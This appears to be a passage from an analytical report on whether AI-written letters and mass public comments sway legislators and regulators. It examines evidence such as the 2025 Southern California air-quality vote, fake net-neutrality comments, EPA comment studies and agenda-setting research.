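The Brazilian and American results may differ for several reasons. A mayor can often send reminder letters without a vote, and the letters cost little, bring in money and face no lobbying against them. A bill in a state legislature has opponents, and a member may already have heard from party leaders and lobbyists on both sides before a lobbyist's briefing arrives, so more facts add little. Information about voters is harder to get and bears on the member's chances of re-election, which would explain why constituents' calls in Michigan had an effect and lobbyists' expertise did not. In research on legislative outcomes, Jeff Smith, a former Missouri state senator, similarly found that campaign contributions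 had no statistically significant effect, while contact from constituents seemed to have a substantial one.

Chance or the choice of bills could also explain part of the contrast. Bergan's coalitions presumably campaigned on bills they thought they could influence.

If the explanation is right, AI-written briefings should have little effect on prominent bills in well-staffed legislatures, which already have plenty of expertise. They should matter more in small towns and on obscure technical questions, where an official may have no other source. AI-written letters that pass for constituents' mail are a more direct threat to legislatures, because they imitate the kind of message that seems to influence legislators.

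### How officials misread the public

False letters are more likely to affect officials who don't know what their constituents think, and Broockman and Skovron found that many state politicians don't. They used surveys from 2012 and 2014 in which 3,765 politicians estimated their constituents' support for policies on nine issues. Politicians of both parties overestimated support for the conservative position, Republicans by more. Republicans tended to see opinion as more conservative than Democrats did even when both were estimating it for the same district.

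In *Do Politicians Outside the United States Also Think Voters Are More Conservative than They Really Are?*, Pilet, Sheffer and colleagues later reported interviews with 866 representatives in Belgium, Canada, Germany and Switzerland. Most of the representatives made the same error, overestimating how conservative voters are.

Broockman and Skovron suspected that constituent mail misled legislators about public opinion, since Republican citizens had been especially likely to contact them. This could happen without any fraud. Suppose 60% of a district's 50,000 adults support a rule, and one supporter in 500 writes to the legislator, as does one opponent in 100. The office receives 60 letters in favour and 200 against, so 77% of the mail opposes a rule that most people want. A sponsor with a few hundred AI-written letters could make the mail even less representative. AI could also make it more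 representative if it made writing easier for supporters who would otherwise not have written.

Letters may not be the main cause of these misperceptions, however. Politicians might also assume that voters agree with them, or listen mostly to party activists. If so, extra letters would change their perceptions less than this example suggests. Politicians can also be uninterested in better information. In *Correcting Bias in Perceptions of Public Opinion Among American Elected Officials*, Kalla and Porter (2021) invited 2,346 legislators to look at data on their own constituents' opinions. Only 11% did, and those who looked were no more accurate afterwards.

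This seems to contradict the New Mexico experiment. There, legislators were sent a survey result about proposals they were about to vote on, while Kalla and Porter's legislators had to look theirs up and had no specific vote at stake. Officials may pay attention to opinion mostly when they need it. The equivalent for a letter campaign is to name the bill and send the letters so they arrive just before the vote.

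### Discounting cheap messages

The main reason to expect AI letters to fail is that officials know letters take little effort to send. A handwritten letter used to be informative partly because it took an hour to write, but long before ChatGPT, advocacy groups let people email a legislator with one click. The Public Affairs Council's *High-Volume Messaging ‘No Longer Works’* summarises a University of Massachusetts Lowell political scientist's argument that legislators now receive so many messages that they tend to disregard them, because volume no longer shows how much senders care.

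Discounting letters reduces the damage from fake ones but creates other errors. For example, an aide who believes that half of all letters are fake might halve every count, even when all the letters in it are real.

| Issue | Genuine letters | Fake letters | Letters received | Aide's estimate of genuine letters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaf blowers | 100 | 300 | 400 | 200 |
| Library hours | 200 | 0 | 200 | 100 |

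Halving every count reduces the aide's overestimate of genuine concern about leaf blowers from 300 letters to 100. But it also makes the aide miss half the people who wrote about library hours, where none of the letters were fake. The fake campaign also reversed the ranking of the two issues, and halving both counts doesn't correct that. AI-written mail could thus affect policy by reducing the influence of real constituents, even if it never persuaded an official.

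An office would do better if it could tell which letters were fake, but detecting AI-written text is an unreliable way to do that. Kreps and Kriner reported in 2023 that software could identify machine-written text with close to 90% accuracy. Suppose a detector catches 90% of AI-written letters and wrongly flags 10% of the others. If 100 of 1,000 letters are AI-written, it will flag 90 of those and 90 written by people. More fundamentally, AI authorship doesn't show that a letter is fake, because real constituents use chatbots to write real complaints, and a sponsor could pay people to write false ones.

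Checking that the sender exists and lives in the district is more useful. It would have stopped the Cornell letters, whose supposed senders didn't exist. But John Kaehny, who runs the watchdog group Reinvent Albany, told Gothamist that a malicious sender could take names from a voter database. The check also doesn't help when real constituents lend their names, as in the wood-stove example.

### AI-written mail in 2026

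Much of the recent evidence about AI-written mail to legislatures comes from Britain and consists mostly of what staff say about their workload. *The Slop Gap* (Davey, 2026) draws on 18 months in an MP's office, where campaign emails took up more and more of the staff's time. Constituents could send one in under a minute, but the office needed hours to deal with a batch, even with a bulk reply. In this year's survey of MPs' staff, which received a record 627 responses (PoliticsHome, *MPs' Staff Report Record Levels Of Psychological Distress From Their Jobs*), respondents estimated that email had doubled in a year, and 64% were struggling to meet the demands of the job, up from less than half.

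It is unclear how much of the increase comes from AI. About half the emails to one Labour MP's office now involve AI in some form, according to a Guardian report relayed in EconoTimes' *AI-Generated Correspondence Adds to UK Public Bodies’ Workload*. This is one office's impression, and it would include an email from a tenant who asked a chatbot to tidy up a complaint about damp. *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services* (2026) plots the volume of requests to 12 government services for which officials or other reputable sources have linked a surge to AI. Only some of the surges began around the release of ChatGPT in 2022, which is another reason for caution.

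Offices sort this mail by purpose more than by author. *Casework Crisis* (Lilly, 2026) divides MPs' mail into casework (requests for help with a problem) and campaign messages about policy, which are usually the larger share. Davey's office sent everyone an automatic reply that gave a longer deadline for mass campaigns. In PoliticsHome's *I use artificial intelligence as an MP*, an MP who receives more than 500 emails a week describes a similar mix, from charities' template campaigns to complex legal problems.

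Such sorting is harder when software words each email differently. Some campaign emails will then probably be sorted with individual letters, where they get more attention and delay casework. Westminster Brief's *Technology* reports that when the MP Chi Onwurah complained in the House of Commons about an inbox full of "lobbyist spam" and foreign bots, she was told that nobody yet had an easy solution. Parliament's digital service is working with members on tools to filter and prioritise their mail.

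Some politicians are stricter about AI-written messages. In *Arguing with the machine*, McCabe, writing as an elected representative, promises to keep answering people who use their own words, including opponents, but won't treat machine-generated manifestos as constituents' opinions. McCabe looks for signs such as balanced paragraphs, confident statute numbers and a style that doesn't suit the supposed author. One legislator in the Cornell experiment used a similar test, and dismissed formal letters because people in that district "write like they talk". Such tests will catch careless campaigns but miss sponsors who ask the software to add a few spelling mistakes. They will also catch constituents who use a chatbot because they write badly or in a second language.

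Other offices may use AI to read their messages. In testimony to the US House of Representatives, Neblo (2025) recommended that members use new technology to synthesise large amounts of input from citizens. A good summary would help an office find the arguments that matter, though a poor one could present a single sponsor's letters as many independent concerns. An office that wants to know what its whole district thinks would learn more from a random poll.

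### When officials ask a chatbot

Officials increasingly use chatbots themselves. US Senate offices may use chatbots such as ChatGPT, but not the most advanced AI tools, according to *As Congress confronts AI, Senate lawmakers are shut off* (McDaniel, 2026). *Lawmakers on Capitol Hill Are Learning to Love AI* (Larreal, 2026) found that members use AI mainly for messaging. Congressional staff and outside advocacy groups are also turning to Claude and ChatGPT to write bills, according to the Politico report mentioned earlier, as summarised in Raw Story's *Insider warns Congress flooded with 'absolutely terrifying' legislation written by AI* (2026). The Economist estimates that AI generates one in ten words spoken in the British Parliament, according to Davey.

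None of this shows that chatbots change officials' minds. A minister may use software to polish a speech without changing their views. To find out, researchers would have to randomise what chatbots tell officials, or which officials have one, and then compare the officials' decisions. No published experiment seems to have done this.

The closest evidence comes from the public. In *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025), participants decided whether they supported several policy proposals, such as public health insurance for all Americans. For some proposals, they spent at least three minutes talking with a chatbot, which they could ask for an explanation or the pros and cons. Although the chatbot had not been told to persuade them, talking with it made participants up to 5 percentage points more likely to take the model's own position.

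It is hard to guess whether an official would move as far. A committee chair who has worked on health insurance for ten years, and whose party has a position on it, probably would not. An aide with an hour to prepare a briefing on an unfamiliar bill is more vulnerable, because the aide might check the facts and still accept the chatbot's choice of which considerations to include.

*Can Commercial LLMs Be Parliamentary Political Companions?* (2026) compares models' reasoning with the official justifications for Romanian bills, and warns that their reliability as advisers needs testing in each field. It also cites research in which models debating one another drifted towards left-leaning positions even when given opposing identities. An AI adviser can therefore be slanted without anyone intending it.

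Drafting may be the easiest way for such a slant to get into a law. Suppose a city council aide asks a chatbot to draft a ban on petrol leaf blowers, and the draft exempts commercial gardeners. The aide has no view on gardeners and leaves the exemption in, and the council keeps it. The law differs from the one the aide would have written alone, although nobody argued for the exemption or changed their opinion. If aides in fifty cities ask the same chatbot, the same exemption could appear in fifty laws.

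## Have floods of AI-assisted comments changed regulators' decisions?

In June 2025, Southern California's air-quality board rejected rules on gas appliances after an advocacy company delivered more than 20,000 emails opposing them. The emails may have decided the vote, but nobody has shown that they did, and the company denies using AI to write them. Studies of federal agencies, mostly using comments submitted before ChatGPT, have found little sign that mass comment campaigns change the content of rules, though a board of local politicians may be easier to sway.

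### The vote in Southern California

The South Coast Air Quality Management District regulates air pollution for more than 17 million people in and around Los Angeles. Its staff spent about two years on two rules to shift sales of household furnaces and water heaters from gas to electric. CalMatters (2025) reported that manufacturers would have had targets for zero-emission sales, starting at 30% in 2027 and reaching 90% in 2036. They would also have paid a fee on every gas appliance they sold. Floodlight's *California board hits pause on plan to phase out gas appliances* reported that the fee was $50 or $100 for appliances within the target and $250 or $500 for those above it. The rules would not have required anyone to replace a working heater. The district expected them to prevent about 2,500 premature deaths.

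On 6 June 2025 the board rejected the rules by 7 votes to 5, against its staff's advice. By then the district had received more than 30,000 written comments, while most items on the board's agenda attract fewer than ten. A *Los Angeles Times* investigation, reprinted by Government Technology as *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*, used public records to show that more than 20,000 comments against the rules came through CiviClick. CiviClick, a Washington company, advertises itself as an AI-powered platform for grassroots advocacy.

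Matt Klink, a public affairs consultant, hired CiviClick for the campaign. Klink is also a partner at a lobbying firm whose clients include the parent company of SoCalGas, the region's gas utility. He did not tell the newspaper who had paid for the emails. CiviClick's chief executive, Chazz Clevinger, said the company had contacted more than half a million people in the region. That is about one email for every 25 people.

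### Who wrote the emails

The number of emails made the district's staff suspicious, so they tried to contact some of the supposed senders. Takemura reports in *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules?* that five of the 172 people replied. Two confirmed sending a message, and three knew nothing about the emails sent in their names.

Three out of five is 60%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 15% to 95%. The five may also be unusual, since people alarmed by a letter they never sent have more reason to answer. The number of false letters among the 172 could be anywhere from 3 (2%), if everyone who didn't reply had sent theirs, to 170 (99%), if none of them had. The district said it could not draw a conclusion.

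Staff found other signs of carelessness or fraud. Several messages came from a single CiviClick address but appeared to be from different people. One email thanked Wayne Nastri, the district's executive officer, for opposing a rule that his agency had written.

It is also unclear whether AI wrote any of the emails. CiviClick sells software that can write a different letter for each supporter, and the *Los Angeles Times* initially suggested that the campaign had used it. Clevinger has since denied this, but Dylan Plummer of the Sierra Club, an environmental group that supported the rules, doesn't believe the denial. The wording of the emails could help settle the question. If most are copies of a few templates, Clevinger is probably right, but thousands of entirely different letters would be hard to explain without software.

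The campaign could have changed the outcome even if neither forgery nor AI made a difference. If 5,000 of the 20,000 emails were forged, the board would still have received 15,000 real ones, and members might have reacted the same way. If Clevinger is telling the truth, AI had no effect on the vote through these emails, however persuasive they were. If AI did vary the wording, its effect depends on how the board would have responded to 20,000 identical form letters, which members might have discounted more heavily.

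### Counting the votes that mattered

California law requires a majority of the board's members to vote in favour before it can act (Public.Law, *Health and Safety Code section 40424*). CalMatters describes a 12-member board and Takemura refers to 13 voting members, but a majority is seven either way, so the five votes in favour were two short.

If one opponent had switched sides, the vote would have been 6–6 and the rules would still have failed. If two had switched, the rules would have passed 7–5. One of the board's 13 members did not vote. If that member had voted in favour, one switch would have been enough to pass the rules.

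The emails could therefore have decided the outcome even if they were unlikely to sway any particular member. Let p be the chance that a member who voted no would have voted yes without the emails. If the seven opponents made up their minds independently, the chance that at least two of them would have switched is

1 − (1 − p)⁷ − 7p(1 − p)⁶

The chance that at least one would have switched is 1 − (1 − p)⁷. The values of p below are invented.

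| Chance that each opponent would have voted yes without the emails | Chance that the emails decided the vote, if two switches were needed | Chance if one was enough |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4% | 30% |
| 10% | 15% | 52% |
| 20% | 42% | 79% |

The members were not really independent, because they sat through the same hearing and could embolden each other. If either all or none of them would have switched, the chance in every cell is p.

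The board could also have passed weaker rules. Legal Planet's *Why Did SoCal Air Regulators Reject Clean Air Rules?* (2025) reports that once the rules were clearly going to fail, the vice chair, Michael Cacciotti, suggested more gradual sales targets. Members instead voted 7–4 to send the rules back to a committee, and said they would not return to the subject that year. With fewer emails, they might have accepted his compromise. The campaign's policy effect might therefore have been to prevent a weaker rule, or to delay one if the board eventually adopts it.

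### Other reasons to vote no

Klink made the strongest claim for the emails' influence, saying that CiviClick "made the ultimate difference". The quote comes from a sponsored article in a magazine for campaign professionals, where both Klink and CiviClick had an interest in looking effective. In a statement to the *Los Angeles Times*, Klink was more modest and called the emails part of a larger effort in which almost 40 local governments and almost 100 business and community groups opposed the rules.

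Unnamed agency insiders told the newspaper that the emails almost certainly influenced the decision. They presumably know the board members, but the only reason the article gives for their view is the unusual number of comments. The district's spokeswoman would not say whether the campaign had influenced the board.

There were several other reasons to vote no:

- **Pressure from local governments.** A coalition that included SoCalGas persuaded officials in dozens of cities to oppose the rules, according to Floodlight. Most board members are themselves city or county politicians, and would have to keep working with these officials.
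- **The threat of a lawsuit.** Bill Essayli, the US attorney in Los Angeles, warned the board in a letter that the federal government would sue if it passed the rules. A federal appeals court had already struck down the city of Berkeley's ban on gas in new buildings in 2023.
- **Cost.** The district estimated that replacing a gas furnace with a heat pump would cost $8,000 more than buying another furnace, although it expected households to save on energy bills. Replacing a whole heating and cooling system would cost about the same or less.

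Members' explanations are consistent with all of these. Janet Nguyen, an Orange County supervisor, mentioned both the cost to residents and the federal warning. Patricia Lock Dawson, the mayor of Riverside, said that Californians were struggling and that poverty was a health issue too. In a statement after the vote, V. Manuel Perez cited the financial burden on homeowners and small businesses (Office of Supervisor V. Manuel Perez, *Supervisor V. Manuel Perez Stands with Local Policymakers in the Coachella Valley*, 2025).

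Public opposition also came up at the meeting, where Carlos Rodriguez, of the city of Yorba Linda, said some constituents were ready to run him out of town. In Legal Planet's *A.I. Pollution in the Air — and the Public Comments*, a supporter of the rules who watched the hearing recalls that many members cited concerned citizens when explaining their votes. They may have meant the emails, or people they had met or heard at the hearing. A press release from the Orange County Board of Supervisors, *The People finally win with latest AQMD ruling* (2025), says that more than 250 people spoke against the rules and defeated them. That figure seems exaggerated, since the *Los Angeles Times* counted about 250 participants on both sides combined.

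We can't tell from a member's stated reason what persuaded them. Klink says the campaign informed residents about the rules' high cost, so a member who voted no because of cost could have picked up that concern from the emails, a mayor or SoCalGas.

The pattern of votes suggests that local politics mattered. All six members from Orange County and the Inland Empire, the area east of Los Angeles, voted no. So did Brenda Olmos, who represents cities in western Los Angeles County. If the six were always going to oppose the rules, the emails changed at most Olmos's vote, and if she had voted yes, the outcome would have depended on the member who didn't vote. But CiviClick may have concentrated on those areas, in which case the pattern could partly reflect its work.

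Several causes may each have been enough to produce a no vote. Suppose either the threatened lawsuit or the emails alone would have led a board member to vote no. Removing only one would not have changed the vote, so neither had an effect by itself, although the two together did. The emails could therefore have impressed every member who voted no and still have had no effect on policy.

### What would show that members switched

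The most useful evidence would be a record of each member's position before the emails arrived. Agency staff and lobbyists often keep informal vote counts. Klink says the campaign had two rounds of outreach, so a researcher could check whether any member changed position after either round.

Email records would show how many messages each member received and how many came from that member's own area. If members who received few emails were as likely to turn against the rules as those who received thousands, the emails probably mattered less. As in the wood-stove example, a private message in which someone blamed the emails would be much stronger evidence of their effect.

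Because only one or two votes had to change, a researcher could focus on the members who seemed least committed. Lock Dawson and Olmos are natural candidates. Lock Dawson told the meeting that it was the board's job to reduce this kind of pollution and that the rules should have been "more carrot than stick", and Olmos was the only opponent from Los Angeles County. Interviews would help, but a member who voted no for other reasons might now find it convenient to blame fake emails.

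### Calls for an investigation

Twenty-two state and local officials asked California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, and four district attorneys in March 2026 to investigate this campaign and a similar one in the San Francisco Bay Area (Sierra Club, *California lawmakers urge Attorney General to investigate AI astroturf campaign*, 2026). Takemura reported around that time that nobody had opened a formal investigation. Also in March, Nastri told the board that the agency was considering a more aggressive way to verify the comments and a secure website for submitting them.

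Prosecutors would look for fraud or identity theft, and they could establish that CiviClick forged thousands of letters without learning whether the emails led any member to vote no. But they could also obtain records that researchers can't, such as CiviClick's logs and its contract with Klink.

California's existing law on bots may not apply to AI-assisted comments sent to regulators. According to a California State Assembly committee analysis, the law bans using a bot to mislead people about its artificial identity in order to sell them something or influence their vote in an election, and a board's vote on a regulation is neither a sale nor an election. KALW's *New bill would allow local governments to disregard AI-generated submissions* (2026) describes a proposal by State Senator Christopher Cabaldon under which AI systems would not count as members of the public. That might help a small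 town whose inbox fills with automated requests. It would be less useful against a campaign like CiviClick's, because its emails carried real people's names and an agency would still have to find out whether those people had agreed.

### A smaller campaign in the Bay Area

The Bay Area's air district had already adopted similar rules in 2023, requiring zero-emission water heaters from 2027. In spring 2026, its staff recommended a one-year delay. *Chevron Gave $150K to Bay Area Group Accused of Using AI* (Green, 2026) reports that at least 85 emails urging caution came from a software company that uses AI. The Bay Area Council, a business group, had paid for them. According to Takemura, ten people named as senders told the *San Francisco Chronicle* that they had never sent such comments.

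The emails asked for more study of the costs to homeowners before the rule took effect, and the staff then proposed to wait. The staff may have been responding to the emails, but they might have proposed a delay anyway, because CalMatters had reported in June 2025 that the district was already amending its rules to give manufacturers more flexibility. The staff's recommendation was also not a final decision.

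The oil company Chevron gave the council about $150,000 between April and June 2026, and the council did not say what the money was for. Takemura dates the emails to 2025. If that is right, the emails came before the donation, so the donation would be weak evidence that Chevron paid for them.

Eighty-five emails may have been as noticeable to staff who usually hear from a handful of residents as the 20,000 were in Southern California. A small number is also easier to pass off as spontaneous. The Southern California emails made staff suspicious partly because there were so many.

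### Letters that reverse the sender's opinion

AI letter-writing tools can also misrepresent the people who use them. A group called Neighbors for Strong Communities offers one to supporters of Paramount's $111 billion merger with Warner Bros. The letters ask California Attorney General Rob Bonta to drop a lawsuit that 12 states have brought to block the merger. Techdirt's *Fake Consumer Group Using AI To Generate Fake Support For Paramount Merger* (2026) reports that the film producer Rachel Antell tried to use the tool to write a letter opposing the merger, but it produced one supporting it, with an invented life story for her. The group says that Paramount does not fund it directly.

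The air district's check could miss such a letter. Staff asked people whether they had sent or authorised a message, and someone who clicked "send" without rereading it would truthfully say yes. To catch it, an agency would have to show people the letter and ask whether they agreed with it.

### Mass comments at the Environmental Protection Agency

In *Lost in the Flood?*, Balla, Beck and colleagues examined all 1,049 mass comment campaigns they could find from 2012 to 2016 on 22 US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) rules. These campaigns predate modern chatbots. They compared the campaigns with 417 ordinary comments from companies, trade associations and advocacy groups, which tend to contain more technical detail.

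The EPA publishes responses to the comments it receives. In them, it mentioned 81% of the campaigns and 79% of the ordinary group comments at least once, but it mentioned the average group comment 14 times and the average campaign three times.

The researchers compared each proposed rule with the final one to see whether it had changed in the way commenters wanted. They recorded whether the rule became stricter, weaker or neither in up to five respects, such as how many companies it covered, how tight its limits were and when it took effect. If a campaign asked for a stricter rule, and the final version covered more factories, regulated the same substances and set looser limits, the score would be 0.33, because the rule moved the campaign's way in one respect out of three.

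Campaigns averaged 0.26 and group comments averaged 0.42. If comments made no difference and the three possible directions were equally likely, the average would be about 0.33, so by this rough benchmark the campaigns did no better than chance.

This is a correlation, and Balla and colleagues don't claim to have measured the effect of campaigns. Part of the gap may come from differences in who used each method. Companies and others subject to the rules wrote 81% of the group comments, while environmentalists and others who stood to benefit from strict rules sponsored 68% of the campaigns. Businesses might have been more successful with either method. In one of the three statistical models, the difference between campaigns and group comments was not significant.

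A high score doesn't prove influence either. In 2015, the head of the EPA told the Senate that the agency had received over a million comments on a rule protecting rivers and wetlands, and that 87.1% supported it. The agency soon finalised the rule, in line with most of the comments. But the agency had proposed the rule itself, so it might well have finalised it without any comments.

*Policy Influence* criticises comparing form letters with technical comments, because the same organisation often sends both. For example, the Sierra Club's lawyers may write a detailed submission while its online campaigners collect signatures for the same cause. The study therefore measured whether whole coalitions got what they wanted, and found little evidence that public pressure directly made them more successful.

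It did find signs that public pressure can influence rules indirectly, through Congress. Members of Congress were more likely to get involved in a rule when groups had mobilised the public, and coalitions that mobilised more members of Congress were more successful. However, these members mostly sided with coalitions led by businesses, while public interest groups ran most of the pressure campaigns. If AI makes it cheap for businesses to produce public support too, they could combine it with the support they already tend to have in Congress.

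Most past campaigns were very different from the one in California. Brookings' *More than spam?* examined 359 rules that the EPA proposed between 2007 and 2014, of which 57 attracted at least one mass campaign. Advocacy groups sponsored three and a half times as many campaigns as industry did, and most campaigns asked the agency to finalise its rule as proposed. Only five rules drew campaigns from industry but not from advocacy groups. Research on these campaigns is therefore more informative about encouraging an agency to do what it had already planned than about stopping it.

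Even when comments don't change an official's mind, they can make a decision easier to defend. In 2011, an EPA official facing a hostile congressional committee cited more than 800,000 supportive comments, about two thirds of them from organised campaigns. A board member in Southern California who already disliked the appliance rules could likewise have cited the emails to justify a vote that might have been the same without them.

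### Requirements that attract comments

A rule can contain hundreds of requirements, and an agency may change a few in response to comments without changing the rule's overall direction. In *Who Gets Heeded?*, Fan and Yao (2026) used language models to look for such changes. They matched 70,075 comments from 36 EPA rulemakings to individual requirements, such as a deadline, a pollution limit or a duty to report.

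Before issuing the final rule, the agency revised 69.0% of the requirements that at least five commenters addressed, compared with 51.5% of the others. But this difference could arise even if the agency ignored every comment. Suppose a controversial rule attracts comments on all its requirements, and the agency rewrites 70% of them for legal reasons. A quiet rule attracts no comments, and the agency rewrites 50% of its requirements. Requirements with comments would then be revised more often, even though the comments caused none of the revisions.

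Fan and Yao dealt with this by comparing requirements within the same rulemaking. Requirements that drew more comments had about 1.5 times the odds of being revised, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.8 to 2.9, so the data are consistent with either no relationship or a fairly strong one. Most of the revisions were to requirements that no commenter had addressed.

Agencies revised 62.3% of the requirements with at least one opposing comment and 68.3% of those with at least one supporting comment, a difference that could easily be due to chance. If agencies simply counted supporters and opponents, they should have revised the opposed requirements more often. The comparison is imperfect because some requirements had both kinds of comment, a supporter may ask for improvements, and a revision can make a requirement either stricter or weaker.

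Agencies often acknowledge comments without acting on them. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) summarises Love's analysis of 854 federal rules from 2017 to 2023. In about two thirds of the cases where an agency cited a comment, it made no corresponding change to the binding text. Love argues that agencies cite comments partly to build a record they can defend in court. An AI campaign may therefore be mentioned many times in an official response without having changed the rule.

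### Fake comments on net neutrality

Fake comments were a problem for federal regulators long before chatbots could write them. In 2017, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) proposed to repeal its net neutrality rules, which required internet providers to treat all traffic equally, and received more than 20 million comments. *How Many Comments is a Lot?* (Marcum and Paine, 2026) attributes most of them to a bot-farm scheme. Techdirt reports that the telecoms industry used the names of fake and dead people to support repeal, and that New York's attorney general later fined companies involved.

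The FCC repealed the rules, but the fake comments probably weren't the reason, because its leaders had proposed the repeal before they asked for comments. The flood may have made real people's opinions easier to dismiss, but that effect would be hard to measure.

Three years earlier, the same agency had apparently given way to a mass campaign. In 2014 it proposed to let internet providers charge more for faster access, but it later changed the proposal to reflect most of the comments. Balla and colleagues quote an analysis according to which the FCC "capitulated to the demands" of the campaigns. But President Obama had also publicly called for stronger rules that November, so the comments may not have been the only cause of the change.

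### Local boards and federal agencies

Federal agencies have legal reasons not to be swayed by a flood of similar comments. Under the Administrative Procedure Act, an agency must consider the relevant points that commenters raise, and a court can overturn a rule if the agency ignored them. Marcum and Paine, who both handled public comments in government, note that the law does not require agencies to consider how many people commented. An agency may have to answer a good argument even if only one person makes it, but repeated comments that say only that people dislike the rule add little, even if there are a million of them.

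Federal agencies also have more practice handling mass comments. The EPA uses software to group near-identical comments and publishes one example from each group with a count of the rest. Its officials aren't elected, though the politicians above them are.

Most members of the Southern California board are elected city and county officials. They voted in public, after a hearing of several hours, on a matter that would affect their constituents' homes. Klink says the campaign helped people write directly to the members. Elected officials have good reason to care how many people are angry, and these may have had no other measure of public opinion. Evidence from votes in state legislatures, where contact from constituents seems to matter, may therefore be a better guide than the research on the EPA.

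The district's staff and elected officials provide a rough comparison. The staff knew about the emails and still recommended the rules, but the elected officials voted the rules down. Staff aren't immune to pressure, though, as the proposed delay in the Bay Area may illustrate. The Southern California staff also had another reason to defend the rules, because they had spent two years working on them.

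Local officials elsewhere have mistaken such emails for real ones. In North Carolina, two county commissioners replied to CiviClick emails supporting a gas pipeline, and the supposed senders had no idea what they were talking about, according to a 2025 E&E News report that Takemura describes. The commissioners found out because they wrote back, which is much harder to do with 20,000 emails than with a few.

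AI could also make federal agencies more responsive to mass campaigns. In a survey of 115 former EPA regulators that Tran and colleagues cite, respondents valued comments that contained data and technical recommendations. Form letters rarely contained either. The average campaign in the study by Balla and colleagues used 227 words, and a quarter used fewer than 100. A sponsor can now use a model to write thousands of letters that each make a different technical argument, and some of those arguments might be good enough to improve the rule.

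Some comments would only take regulators time to answer, but that delay can be enough for a sponsor who wants to keep the existing rules. The number of comments on federal rules was already growing. Marcum and Paine count an average of about 279,000 published comments a year from 2008 to 2015, and 1.52 million a year from 2016 to 2025. The later period includes almost seven years before ChatGPT, so we can't attribute most of that growth to AI without evidence that it came at the end of the period.

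## Can a persuasion campaign change what the press and politicians discuss?

Comment campaigns like those in California try to influence a decision that officials have already scheduled. A campaign can also try to influence which subjects officials take up, often by getting the press to cover them. Studies that predate modern chatbots give good evidence that a few news stories can change what people discuss, and that coverage can change some government decisions. Research on AI has mostly shown that newspapers and parliaments now publish AI-written text, but we can't infer from this whether AI has changed what they discuss.

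### Why attention matters

In 1963, Bernard Cohen wrote that the press often fails to tell people what to think but is "stunningly successful in telling its readers what to think about". *The Agenda-Setting Function of Mass Media* (McCombs and Shaw, 1972) tested this idea with 100 voters in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, who had not yet settled on a candidate during the 1968 US presidential campaign. McCombs and Shaw asked them what the government should concentrate on, regardless of what politicians were saying. Their answers closely matched the emphasis in the newspapers, magazines and television news that reached the town, with a correlation of 0.967 for prominent stories and 0.979 for minor ones.

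This doesn't prove that the coverage caused the voters' concerns, as McCombs and Shaw acknowledged. Editors might have covered what their readers already worried about, and the Vietnam War gave both good reason to think about foreign policy. The correlation of 0.967 is also imprecise, because the study's tables list five main issues. With five data points, its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.58 to nearly 1.

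In 18 of 24 comparisons, the concerns of voters who leaned towards a candidate matched the news about all the parties better than the news about their own party. This is evidence against another possible explanation, that voters noticed only the news about their preferred candidate.

Researchers later extended the theory from issues to their attributes, as Weaver, McCombs and Shaw describe in *Agenda-Setting Research* (2004). For example, coverage of a leaf-blower ban might lead readers to see it as a question of noise or of gardeners' costs.

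Agenda-setting can change policy without changing anyone's view of an issue. Suppose six of the nine members of a city council already favour lower speed limits near schools, but the council has time for only ten of thirty proposals. The local paper runs a series on dangerous crossings, and the council then takes up the lower limits and passes them 6–3. A survey of opinions on speed limits would show no effect, even though the coverage led to a new law and displaced another proposal.

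A persuasion campaign can affect an election by changing which subjects the press covers. A voter who trusts one party on crime and the other on health care may vote for the party they trust on whichever subject is getting more coverage.

### A coin toss for news stories

Journalists tend to cover issues that people are already discussing, so researchers can't measure the effect of coverage by comparing weeks with and without it. In *How the news media activate public expression and influence national agendas* (2017), King, Schneer and White avoided this problem by persuading news outlets to let a coin toss decide when they published.

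Forty-eight outlets, most of them small, took part in the trial runs or the main experiments. They included The Nation, Ms. Magazine and High Country News. For each experiment, the researchers chose one of 11 broad policy areas, such as immigration, climate or jobs. Between two and five outlets volunteered, agreed on a narrower subject and wrote roughly one story each. The researchers then picked two consecutive weeks in which they expected no major news in that area, and flipped a coin to decide which week the outlets would publish. In the other week, the outlets tried not to publish more than usual on the subject.

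The researchers ran 35 of these experiments between October 2014 and March 2016, and used software to count Twitter posts about each policy area. On the first day, the stories increased posts by 19.4%, or about 4,400. The effect had faded to about zero by the sixth day. King and colleagues estimate that the stories produced 13,166 extra posts in total. That is equal to 62.7% of an average day's posts, or 10.4% of the whole week's.

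About 3,300 additional people joined the discussion on the first day, so the increase did not come only from enthusiasts posting more. The balance of opinion in the posts also moved 2.3 percentage points towards the side the stories favoured. The stories may have persuaded some people, or people who already agreed with them may have spoken up.

The coin toss makes the comparison fair. The outlets had already written the stories, so public interest in a subject could not affect which week they ran. A surprise event, such as a court ruling on immigration, was equally likely in the week with the stories and the week without them.

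The experiments also treated the whole country as a single unit each week. If the researchers had instead shown the stories to randomly chosen readers, those readers could have discussed them with the control group. Discussion of the first week's stories could still have continued into the second week and made the estimate too low, but probably not by much, since page views of the stories fell by 95.7% between the first day and the sixth.

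The size of the effect is uncertain. Each experiment was expensive, so King and colleagues ran them only until the result was statistically significant. They say a rough confidence interval would run from about zero to twice the estimate. Stopping at significance also tends to produce overestimates, because a chance run of large effects ends the study early.

The experiments nevertheless provide good evidence that a few small outlets can change what thousands of people discuss for several days. The experiments did not measure whether Congress held a hearing or any member introduced a bill. The results also apply only to quiet weeks. King and colleagues suggest that effects could be larger at other times, for instance when outlets add to a story that is already popular. But big news on an unrelated subject could crowd a story out.

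### Do politicians follow the public's attention?

In *Who Leads?* (2019), Barberá, Casas and colleagues used Twitter to study whether members of Congress take up issues before or after the public does. They collected 651,116 tweets that members sent in 2013 and 2014, as well as tweets from random American users, people who followed major news outlets, supporters of each party, and 36 large media organisations. Software sorted the members' tweets into topics, from which the researchers identified 46 political issues, such as the minimum wage, Ebola and student debt. They measured how much attention each group gave each issue every day.

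Their method, called vector autoregression, tests whether one group's attention to an issue helps predict another group's attention later. Leaving out some technical details, the equation for Democrats in Congress is:

attention today = usual attention to the issue + weighted sum of every group's attention on each of the past seven days + unexplained change

Each of the other groups has a similar equation. The weighted sum includes the Democratic members' own past attention, which helps avoid mistaking a discussion they were already having for one the public started. If supporters' attention on Monday still improves the prediction of members' attention on Tuesday, the supporters "lead" in a statistical sense.

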